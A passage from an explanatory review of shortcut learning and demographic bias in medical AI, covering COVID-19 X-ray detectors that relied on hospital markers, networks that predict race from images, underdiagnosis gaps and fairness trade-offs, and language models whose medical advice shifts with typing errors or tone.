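Covering up the metal token would not have solved the problem. Another network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It divided each image into 49 regions, and in NIH images an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Using X-rays from a single hospital would not have fully solved the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly sorted all 6,254 portable test X-rays into those from the wards and those from the emergency department, which used scanners from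 different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a detector could still have used the department as a clue.

### Half the performance lost on outside data

DeGrave and colleagues tested their COVID-19 detectors on a second dataset of 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The detectors had done well on held-out images from the first dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones.

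The researchers had expected the Spanish data to be safer for training because all of it came from one region. But detectors trained on it also did well on test images from the same data and poorly on the first dataset. In the Spanish data, the negative images came from one hospital and the positive images from several, and the two groups covered different periods.

A drop on outside data does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, so DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, showed the same drop, which suggests that the cause was not just the network's complexity. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently. Images in publications probably tend to show obvious cases, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive even when the lungs look normal. The performance gap remained when the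 researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) compared two training sets of similar size. One was COVIDx, a public collection from the developers of the COVID-Net detector. The other came from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group that had collected positive and negative X-rays in the same hospitals over the same months.

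| Training data | AUC, own test images | AUC, three outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The COVIDx model fell from a perfect score to little better than chance, which is close to what the formula predicts for a model that recognises only an X-ray's source. Anyone who chose between the two models by their internal scores would have picked the wrong one.

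### From attribution maps to swapped markers

To find out which shortcuts their detectors used, DeGrave and colleagues first made attribution maps with a method called expected gradients. It compares an image z with many reference images z′, in this case X-rays without COVID-19 from the training data. The importance of pixel i is

the average of (z_i − z′_i) · ∂f(z′ + α(z − z′))/∂z_i, over random z′ and random α between 0 and 1.

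The expression in the brackets after f blends the two images, and the derivative measures how strongly the output responds to pixel i in that blend. Suppose the output rises by 2 for each unit of a pixel's brightness. If the pixel has a value of 0.9 in this image and averages 0.4 in the references, its importance is 2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the sources, and arrows that appeared only in the online collection. In one positive X-ray the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another only the diaphragm stood out. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in any of these places. However, side markers are bright letters on a dark background, and Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment showed that maps can highlight such features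 even when a network has not learned to rely on them.

In the second method, DeGrave and colleagues trained one network, G, to turn negative X-rays into images that looked like positive ones, and another, F, to do the reverse. Each was trained to produce images that a further network, itself trained to tell real images from generated ones, would classify as real. Training also penalised the difference between an X-ray, z, and F(G(z)), the result of converting it and then converting it back, so that G would keep most of the patient's anatomy. The researchers could then compare an X-ray with its altered version to see what had changed.

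G and F made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, so the data did contain real signs of disease. They also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. Unlike an attribution map, an image altered this way shows how a feature would have to change, and it can reveal differences spread over the whole picture.

However, G and F were trained on the X-rays without using the detectors, so they revealed what separated the two collections, but not necessarily what the detectors relied on. The researchers therefore ran the detectors on the altered images, and their outputs usually changed. This shows that the detectors responded to something G and F had altered, but not which alterations mattered, because the lungs, markers and borders had changed together.

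In the third step, DeGrave and colleagues isolated one cause by swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and leaving the rest of each image unchanged. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, dividing them by about 280. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the marker did, and only about four raised the negative one's score more.

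This intervention test is the strongest evidence, because it measures how the detector responds to a single change unrelated to the patient's lungs. The random patches show that not just any edit of that size would have had the same effect. The researchers used the maps and generated images to choose what to swap. These had also suggested that the detectors used the position of the shoulders, which sat higher in the positive images. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, the detector's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold.

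The reported figures for the marker swap come from one pair of X-rays, so they do not show how much of the detectors' overall performance depended on markers. The random patches also matched the markers in size but not in brightness. A stricter comparison would swap in a marker from another X-ray of the same class. In a broader intervention, Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs entirely when testing other COVID-19 classifiers, and some of the classifiers performed as well as before.

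### Shortcuts that work in every hospital

Testing on another hospital's images exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts may work almost everywhere. They trained networks to predict a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, and these networks remained accurate on outside data.

The direction of the X-ray matters because it depends on how ill the patient is. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* explains that severely ill patients usually lie down for the X-ray, which passes through them from front to back, while healthier patients stand and it passes from back to front. Suppose that in every hospital, 70% of COVID-19 patients and 40% of other patients have front-to-back X-rays. By the same formula as before, a detector that recognised only the direction would have an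 AUC of ½(1 + 0.7 − 0.4) = 0.65. Testing it at another hospital would give the same score, although the detector used no information about the lungs. Networks can also predict a patient's race from an X-ray, and race could become a shortcut in the same way if infection rates differ between groups.

DeGrave and colleagues inferred that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They had attributed half of it to shortcuts that failed on outside data. Part of the other half could come from shortcuts that also worked on outside data, but they did not measure how much these contributed.

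A shortcut based on age or sex may be statistically correct and still mislead a doctor. DeGrave gave the example of a detector that identifies a patient as elderly and therefore more likely to have COVID-19. The doctor already knows the patient's age, so treating the detector's answer as independent evidence from the lungs would count age twice.

Other shortcuts come from treatment, as in the asthma case. Zech and colleagues mention detectors for a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network may learn to detect the tube. It could then score well in every hospital but miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and need a diagnosis, because they have no tube yet. Testers have to suspect such a shortcut before they can detect it, since they need to measure accuracy separately on patients without tubes, or on X-rays taken in the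 same direction.

### Diagnosing patients from silence

The same confounding occurs in sound recordings. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) examined five collections of recordings that researchers use to develop tests for conditions such as depression and Parkinson's disease. They trained classifiers on the full recordings, on the first second only, and on the parts where a program detected no speech. In most of the collections, the first second usually contained silence, background noise or the experimenter's voice.

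The table gives their results with features from wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model. The F1 score combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds. The scores shown are averages over the classes, and a perfect score is 1.

| Collection | What the classifier predicted | Full recording | First second | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
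| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma used it to test whether the recording site could be identified from silence, and it could. In TORGO, silence was slightly more informative than the full recordings. In an analysis of TORGO with a different feature set, the most important features concerned loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. But after the researchers equalised the loudness, silence still gave a score of 0.92, so other cues must have remained.

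The evidence is weaker for some of the other collections. About 24% of the people in DAIC-WOZ have depression, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66, not far below 0.74. In MDVR-KCL, the classifier did much better with speech than without it. Even the TORGO result is based on few people, because only about a fifth of the collection's 15 speakers were in the test set.

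Jouaiti and Ma accept that they have not identified the cues or shown that all the performance comes from confounders. A classifier trained on silence shows that a shortcut is available, but one trained on full recordings might still rely mainly on speech. Their test still takes little effort and needs no attribution map. Any developer can run it by deleting the part of the input that should matter and checking whether the score falls.

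### Preventing the shortcut

Correction methods can do little under worst-case confounding, where an image's source perfectly predicts its label. Group DRO, for example, reduces the error of the worst-performing group, but two of the four groups here are empty because the dataset has no positive images from the NIH and no negative images from the online collection. Other methods make a network ignore anything that reveals the source, but here that would also make it ignore the signs of disease.

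Cropping the images to the lungs removes the side markers but not differences in contrast and sharpness, which vary with the scanner and its software. Zhang and colleagues found a way to detect these differences before training a COVID-19 model. They divided 46,894 normal X-rays at random into two classes and altered the contrast or sharpness of one class. A network trained to separate the classes could learn only that alteration, because none of the patients had visible disease.

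They then applied these networks to COVID-19 datasets. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that contrast or sharpness did not distinguish positive from negative images. On COVIDx, the networks scored 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness, although their training data included no COVID-19 cases. On three collections that medical professionals had assembled, they scored between 0.45 and 0.56. This method only finds shortcuts that somebody already suspects, but it tests the data directly and doesn't depend on interpreting a heatmap.

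The most reliable remedy is to collect better data. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative X-rays, and that doctors help identify possible confounders. DeGrave and colleagues also suggest predicting something an X-ray can show, such as how severe the visible signs are. A system described in *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* took a similar approach at a national COVID-19 screening facility, detecting pneumonia rather than COVID-19. Its developers adjusted it on more than 4,000 local X-rays, and in use it reached an AUC of 0.95, measured against senior radiologists' judgements.

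### Whether the detectors harmed patients

A detector that fails in a new hospital can lead doctors to the wrong diagnosis and treatment. A false negative might put an infectious patient on an ordinary ward, while a false positive might put an uninfected patient among infectious ones or delay the search for the real illness.

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance*, tested a detector in practice by connecting it to the patient records system of 12 hospitals in Minnesota. They had trained it mostly on local X-rays and cropped the images to the lungs to discourage shortcuts. It scored above 0.95 on public datasets but 0.70 on new patients. Shortcuts probably don't explain the whole difference, because many people with mild COVID-19 have few visible signs on an X-ray. Morton (2022), in *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world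 trial*, reports that two experienced radiologists were right 67.8% and 68.6% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the detector.

The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, trained ten published model designs on X-rays from hospitals across the UK. The models did adequately on other British patients but poorly on Spanish ones. Even with this better training data, they were better at detecting the disease in men than in women.

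No source identifies a patient harmed by one of these detectors. The epidemiologist Laure Wynants, whose team reviewed 232 COVID-19 prediction tools and found none fit for clinical use, said that some were already in hospitals. "I fear that they may have harmed patients," she told MIT Technology Review. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors normally relied on laboratory tests. According to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where he worked, several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

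The AI Incident Database's *Incident 173* lists COVID-19 tools as having harmed doctors and patients, but its only source is the MIT Technology Review article, and it names no particular system or victim. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence of safety, because Wynants found that some hospitals had signed nondisclosure agreements with the companies that sold them AI tools, and some doctors told her they were not allowed to say which tools they used.

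## Medical image models that can tell a patient's race

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks could predict a patient's race from X-rays and scans, which radiologists generally consider impossible. Unlike the side markers that revealed an X-ray's source to COVID-19 detectors, the signal these networks use is one that nobody has managed to see. If a diagnostic model relied on this signal and missed disease more often in Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same images would have no way to notice. But a model that can predict race does not necessarily rely on it to diagnose, and much of the later research examines whether diagnostic models do.

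### Predicting race from X-rays and scans

The networks learned to predict patients' self-reported race, which Gichoya and colleagues treat as a social category rather than a biological one. The main experiments used three collections of more than 220,000 chest X-rays each: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private collection from Emory University. Networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients, each group from the rest, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out images from the collection they were trained on and 0.91 to 0.98 on the other two collections. Other networks, which only had to tell Black from White patients, reached AUCs of 0.96 on chest CT scans, 0.91 on X-rays of the neck and 0.81 on mammograms.

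The researchers then checked whether known differences between the groups could explain these scores:

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age | 0.61 |
| Several at once | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.64 to 0.65 |
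| Bone density | Train on X-rays with the brightest pixels darkened | 0.94 to 0.96 |

In the first four tests the model was given no image and did poorly, so these factors explain little of the networks' success. In the last test the network was given images with most of the bone information removed and did almost as well as before, although some bone may have remained visible. However, a network trained on a version of MIMIC-CXR with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75. Disease may therefore matter more than the diagnoses alone suggest, unless the network did worse because it was trained on fewer images.

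Next, Gichoya and colleagues degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and networks trained on such images could predict race until the blurring became severe. A high-pass filter keeps fine detail and removes broad shapes. Networks trained on these images still predicted race well even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the predictions were better than chance.

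### Why attribution maps did not help

Attribution maps did not reveal the cue the networks used. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that five radiologists examined the maps and that no part of the body stood out consistently. The published paper calls the maps "non-contributory". When the researchers covered the highlighted areas, the networks did worse but still had an AUC of at least 0.67.

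The team also divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blanking out any one of them left the AUC for telling White patients from others at 0.90 or 0.91. A network given only one square from the top row scored 0.87 or 0.88, while one given only the bottom middle square scored 0.60. A network can therefore detect race from most regions of an image, as it could the hospital in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data. An attribution map shows where the evidence is, so it provides little information when the evidence is almost everywhere.

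### The part played by how staff take the images

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that differences in how staff take X-rays could explain the results. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment could still predict race, and the Boston and Stanford hospitals presumably imaged all their patients the same way.

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, traced part of the signal that networks use to identify race to the way the images were taken, and found that correcting for this reduced underdiagnosis bias. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe the patient's position relative to the beam as a major contributor to that signal. Position often reflects how ill a patient is, so a network might partly be detecting the circumstances of a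 patient's care.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports similar evidence from ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately at several institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise reliably. The researchers concluded that the networks had inferred race from known confounders. Nobody has yet fully explained how networks predict race from chest X-rays.

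### Equal accuracy, unequal diagnosis

The concern about race prediction grew out of evidence that diagnostic models already treated groups differently. The false negative rate is the share of ill patients whom a model calls healthy:

false negative rate = (ill patients called healthy) / (all ill patients).

Two groups can have the same accuracy but very different false negative rates. Suppose a model examines 1,000 patients from each group, 200 of whom are ill:

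| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients called healthy | 20 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Healthy patients called ill | 80 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

The model makes 100 mistakes in each group, but an ill person in group B is four times as likely to go home untreated. Measuring accuracy separately for each group would not reveal this.

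In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues looked for such gaps in networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH archive and all three combined. They examined the answer "no finding", which means that the network detected no disease. When an ill patient gets this answer, the network has missed the disease, but the paper counts the error as a false positive for "no finding" and so reports underdiagnosis as a false positive rate.

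In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection in the study with race and insurance data available, the networks underdiagnosed Black and Hispanic patients more often than others. They also missed disease more often in women, people under 20 and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans on low incomes. Underdiagnosis could be worse for patients in more than one of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, were underdiagnosed more often than White women. The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms, as in group B, which means the networks leaned towards calling these patients healthy rather than simply being less accurate for them.

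The pattern differed in the NIH archive, where the networks underdiagnosed men and people over 80 the most, although the estimate for people over 80 came from very few images. The true gaps could be larger than the measured ones. A program had extracted the diagnoses from doctors' reports, so if a doctor had missed a disease, a network that also missed it would have been counted as right.

### A model can encode race without using it

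Banerjee and colleagues offered evidence that disease-detection models recognise a patient's race, but this alone does not show that the models underdiagnose Black patients as a result. They took a network trained to detect disease, froze everything except its last layer, and trained a new last layer to predict race. The network then identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, although its other layers had never been trained on race. They inferred that disease detectors were likely to learn cues about race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

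Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, objected that a network can encode race, meaning that the information is present in its features, without using it for diagnosis. Suppose the last layer of a network receives two numbers for each patient. The first measures fluid around the lungs, and the second happens to differ between racial groups. If the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 0, the second number does not affect the diagnosis. A researcher can still predict race by training a new last layer that gives them weights of 0 and 1.

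To show that this was more than a theoretical possibility, Glocker and colleagues repeated the test on networks that had little or no chance to learn about race. The figures are for CheXpert:

| What the frozen network had learned | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
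| Everyday objects, from ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network that had never been trained on X-rays did as well on the test as the disease detector. So although any model that uses race would pass the test, passing it doesn't show that a model uses race.

Glocker and colleagues also asked how much of the underdiagnosis gap came from differences between the patients. In CheXpert, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than the others, and the network tended to rate younger patients as healthier. When the researchers drew new test sets in which the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, the gaps for "no finding" disappeared in CheXpert and shrank considerably in MIMIC-CXR. But they could not explain why the networks were still worse at detecting pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in Black patients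 from CheXpert.

This changes the likely cause of the "no finding" gap, but the gap can still harm patients. Hospitals do not treat a rebalanced sample of patients, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that underdiagnosing one group more than another disadvantages its members even if the disease is less common among them.

### Testing for a shortcut by changing what a model encodes

If a model's unfairness comes from using race, changing how much it encodes about race should change how unfair it is. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, turned this into a method. They gave each network one last layer for the diagnosis and another for a sensitive attribute such as age or race, and trained the shared layers to minimise

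L(diagnosis) + λ · L(attribute).

A positive λ makes the shared layers learn more about the attribute, while a negative λ trains them to make it harder to predict. To test whether networks that encode more about the attribute are also less fair, the researchers intervened on the training rather than on the image, training five networks at each of 25 values of λ.

They first tried it on the detection of effusion in patients of different ages, where they could control the answer. Removing some patients from the training data made age a better clue to the disease, and the rank correlation between age encoding and unfairness rose from 0.22 to 0.67 (0 means no consistent relationship and 1 a perfect one). When they balanced the ages instead, the relationship disappeared. How strongly a network encodes an attribute such as age is a poor guide to its fairness, because networks trained on the two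 altered datasets could predict age equally well, to within about nine years, but performance changed by 47% per decade of life in one case and 1.6% in the other.

Brown and colleagues then applied the test to race, using networks that detected an enlarged heart in CheXpert images. Networks that encoded more about race were less fair, with a correlation of 0.47, so they appeared to use race as a shortcut. Some of the networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate. By contrast, a skin model encoded age strongly and was much worse at detecting acne in older people, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no clear effect on this gap. Removing information about age would probably not have fixed the problem.

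The test can't isolate race as cleanly as swapping a side marker isolates the marker, because features that reveal race may also reveal something else, such as the severity of an illness, and changing λ may alter both. It still gives much better evidence than showing that a network encodes race.

Brown and colleagues count a model's use of an attribute as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model that ignored these differences might do worse. But relying on even a useful association can lead a model to misdiagnose people who do not fit it, such as a man with breast cancer.

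### Corrections that work in one hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing such shortcuts makes models fairer, and whether those models stay fair in other hospitals, in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients by age, sex and race, and six training methods.

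Networks that encoded more about a patient's group tended to have larger differences between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.71 for race in detecting effusion, and 0.81 for sex and race combined in deciding that there was no finding. These correlations do not prove that the encoding caused the differences, since the training settings could have affected both, but they are consistent with Brown and colleagues' result for race and enlarged hearts.

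At the original hospital, an ordinary network's false negative rate for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Two correction methods, Group DRO and DANN, closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC. DANN trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, and trains the first network to produce features that prevent accurate predictions.

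The gains in fairness did not reliably carry over to X-rays from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared each network's fairness at the original hospital with its fairness on outside data for 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient group. For effusion and age, the two were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). But in five combinations the correlation was negative, so networks that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak.

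In one example, a network trained on CheXpert underdiagnosed men and women almost equally. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital, the underdiagnosis rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A correction made with the first hospital's data cannot account for a change in patients or equipment that affects one group more than another.

Developers who have no data from the new hospital can still improve their chances of a fair result by choosing the network that encodes the least about patients' groups. Averaged over 42 settings, this led to smaller gaps on outside data than choosing the network that had been fairest on its original data. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, advised hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough.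 By May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology. Yang and colleagues note that the agency does not require outside validation, and recommend that hospitals keep monitoring how well a model works for each group after it goes into use.

### Foundation models and tissue slides

Many developers now build on foundation models, which are large pretrained models such as CLIP. Glocker's team analysed an early one for chest X-rays in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023). According to Sutariya and Petersen, racial groups differed more in that model's features than in those of a network trained for a single disease. The later *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on images and text. The model's underdiagnosis rates for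 women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding, use and group gaps separately. They took the list of numbers that a foundation model produces for each X-ray and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from the patient's race. They then retrained a simple classifier on what remained:

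dependence on race = AUC before removal − AUC after removal.

Across six models, race was easy to predict, with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing it lowered the AUC for diagnosis by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing it lowered the AUC for diagnosis by 0.018, twelve times as much. Removing race didn't help with fairness either. The difference in AUC between the best- and worst-served racial groups went from 0.071 to 0.070, and it grew to 0.079 when the researchers removed heart failure and an irregular heartbeat instead.

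Kim and colleagues suggest that the gap mainly reflects differences in how common the diseases are in each group and how they appear on X-rays. Some of the gap is due to chance, because the smaller groups contain few patients. The groups' AUCs were close when averaged over all the diagnoses, ranging from 0.752 to 0.767.

Kim and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' because the two studies changed different things. Yang and colleagues trained whole networks, while Kim and colleagues left the foundation models frozen and removed only the information about race that a linear formula could capture. A small neural network could still predict race from the remaining numbers with an AUC of 0.91. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) had the same problem with another method of linear removal, and leaves open whether its results hold for models that developers retrain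 end to end. Kim and colleagues' result therefore shows that a simple classifier barely uses race in linear form, but it is weaker evidence about a hospital system whose developers have adjusted every layer.

Sutariya and Petersen tried changing the images instead. They trained disease detectors on MIMIC-CXR, tested them on CheXpert, and measured how well a new last layer could predict race:

| Images | AUC, race | AUC, diagnosis | Gap between racial groups in diagnostic AUC |
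|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Everything outside the lungs blanked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Cropping slightly reduced both the encoding of race and the gap, and barely affected diagnosis. Blanking out the surroundings reduced the encoding most, but made diagnosis worse and left the gap unchanged. On MIMIC-CXR itself, cropping did not reduce the encoding, and the gap was slightly larger.

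Models can also infer race and sex from pathology slides, which hold tissue for viewing under a microscope, according to the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*. Some models have been less accurate at identifying types of lung cancer in African American patients, which the review attributes partly to imbalanced data. It also reports that FAIR-Path, a training method designed to make models fairer, reduced differences between groups by up to 88.5%.

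### Choosing what counts as fair

Developers need to know what causes a gap between racial groups to know what to repair. If a network uses race as a shortcut, they can try to remove the shortcut, but this will not help if the cause is a bad label. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes an algorithm that underestimated how much care Black patients needed because it used past spending as a measure of illness. Correcting that measure substantially increased the number of Black patients selected for extra care.

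But an explanation, however faithful, cannot settle which differences between groups are unfair. Suppose a model misses 10% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients in both groups, but illness is more common in group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 300 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Ill patients missed | 30 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 70 (10%) | 90 (10%) |
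| Flagged patients who are ill | 270 of 340 (79%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| Patients called healthy who are ill | 30 of 660 (4.5%) | 10 of 820 (1.2%) |

The error rates are equal, but a warning is much less reliable in group B, and a clean result is less reliable in group A. When groups have different rates of disease, no imperfect model can make all of these figures equal. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this conflict in real data too. Their networks generally missed a larger share of ill women than of ill men, but a woman classified as healthy was less likely to be ill than a man classified as healthy.

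Yang and colleagues found a similar conflict with calibration. In a well-calibrated network, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk turn out to be ill. For the "no finding" task, networks with more equal error rates tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

A hospital could equalise underdiagnosis rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but it would then have to know each patient's race, and race has no clear boundaries. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues add that combining race, sex and age quickly increases the number of thresholds and leaves fewer patients for setting each one. Equalising overdiagnosis as well can require making the model worse for one group without making it better for another.

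The most important measure depends on how the model's answer is used. If a hospital uses a model to decide who sees a doctor first, missed disease delays treatment, which is a good reason to prioritize equal false negative rates across groups. If a positive answer leads straight to a risky procedure, patients may care more about how often a positive answer is right.

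## Language models that judge people differently after irrelevant changes to the text

The X-ray models that missed more disease in some groups did so consistently. A model can also treat people unequally if irrelevant details change its answers more for some people than for others. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are at risk of this because they process everything a person types, including spelling mistakes, nervous phrasing and a first name. Patients already ask them for medical advice, and employers use them to screen job applications.

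### Patient messages with typing errors

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect medical advice. The changes imitated patients with health anxiety, limited English or little computer experience, among other groups. For example, a program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, or added spaces and line breaks at 1.5%. A language model rewrote other messages to sound uncertain ("I think I've developed a rash") or colourful ("Oh god, I've developed a rash").

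The researchers used 61 questions from invented cancer patients and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, leaving out conditions that depend on sex. They gave these questions and posts to GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. For each answer, they recorded whether the model told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or referral.

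Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different advice when the same message is repeated. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore measured how much the advice varied when they repeated the original message, and subtracted this from the variation they found after changing the text. The table shows the remaining change in advice on managing at home, in percentage points. The last column counts patients whom a model told to manage at home only after the text was changed, although doctors' answers showed that they needed more care.

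| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Advice on visits and tests changed less, by about 3 points on average. Llama-3-8B wrote the gender and tone changes and sorted the answers, so its mistakes could have added to these figures, although the researchers checked its work by hand.

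After the researchers added extra spaces to the text, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Most of the changes shifted advice on whether to see a clinician more for women than for men, and the models more often wrongly stopped recommending a visit for women. Advice on managing at home was sometimes less stable for men, but the models still wrongly told more women than men to manage at home.

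Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed. This is weaker evidence of bias, because even the best model guessed right only 55% of the time. The guesses may reflect the medical problem instead. GPT-4, for example, gave no urgent advice to any cancer patient it guessed was a woman, so the two groups may have differed in how ill they were.

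### Equal accuracy, unequal stability

The overall accuracy of the advice did not change, even though the models wrongly sent more people home. To see how this can happen, suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice to n patients. After a change to the text, b right answers become wrong and c wrong answers become right. The flip rate is the share of answers that change:

flip rate = (b + c) / n

change in accuracy = (c − b) / n.

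If b and c are equal, accuracy stays the same however many answers flip. Take two groups of 100 patients:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before the change | 90 | 90 |
| Right answers that become wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong answers that become right | 2 | 8 |
| Right answers after the change | 90 | 90 |
| Flip rate | 4% | 16% |

An auditor who measured each group's accuracy before and after the change would find 90% every time, even though the advice is four times as likely to change for someone in group B. Suppose also that every change is from "see a doctor" to "stay at home". In group B, eight people who did not need a doctor now get the right advice, but eight who did need one are wrongly told to stay at home, compared with only two in group A.

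An auditor can measure how often irrelevant changes to the text flip a model's judgments without knowing which judgments are right, but needs to know that to decide whether the flips are harmful.

### Comparing the models with doctors

Tone might carry some medical information, since a patient who writes "Oh god" may be in more distress, so a fair test has to check whether doctors change their advice too. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,356 judgements from ten doctors and compared them with the answers of five models. They treated the majority view of three doctors on the original text as correct. Their tone changes were milder than the earlier ones, and one colourful version read "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?"

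On the original texts, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual doctors did (90.5%). Colourful wording lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. But doctors also reacted to tone. Their score on tests and referrals was 92.1% for the original texts and 84.5% for the colourful ones, although the two figures cover different sets of cases.

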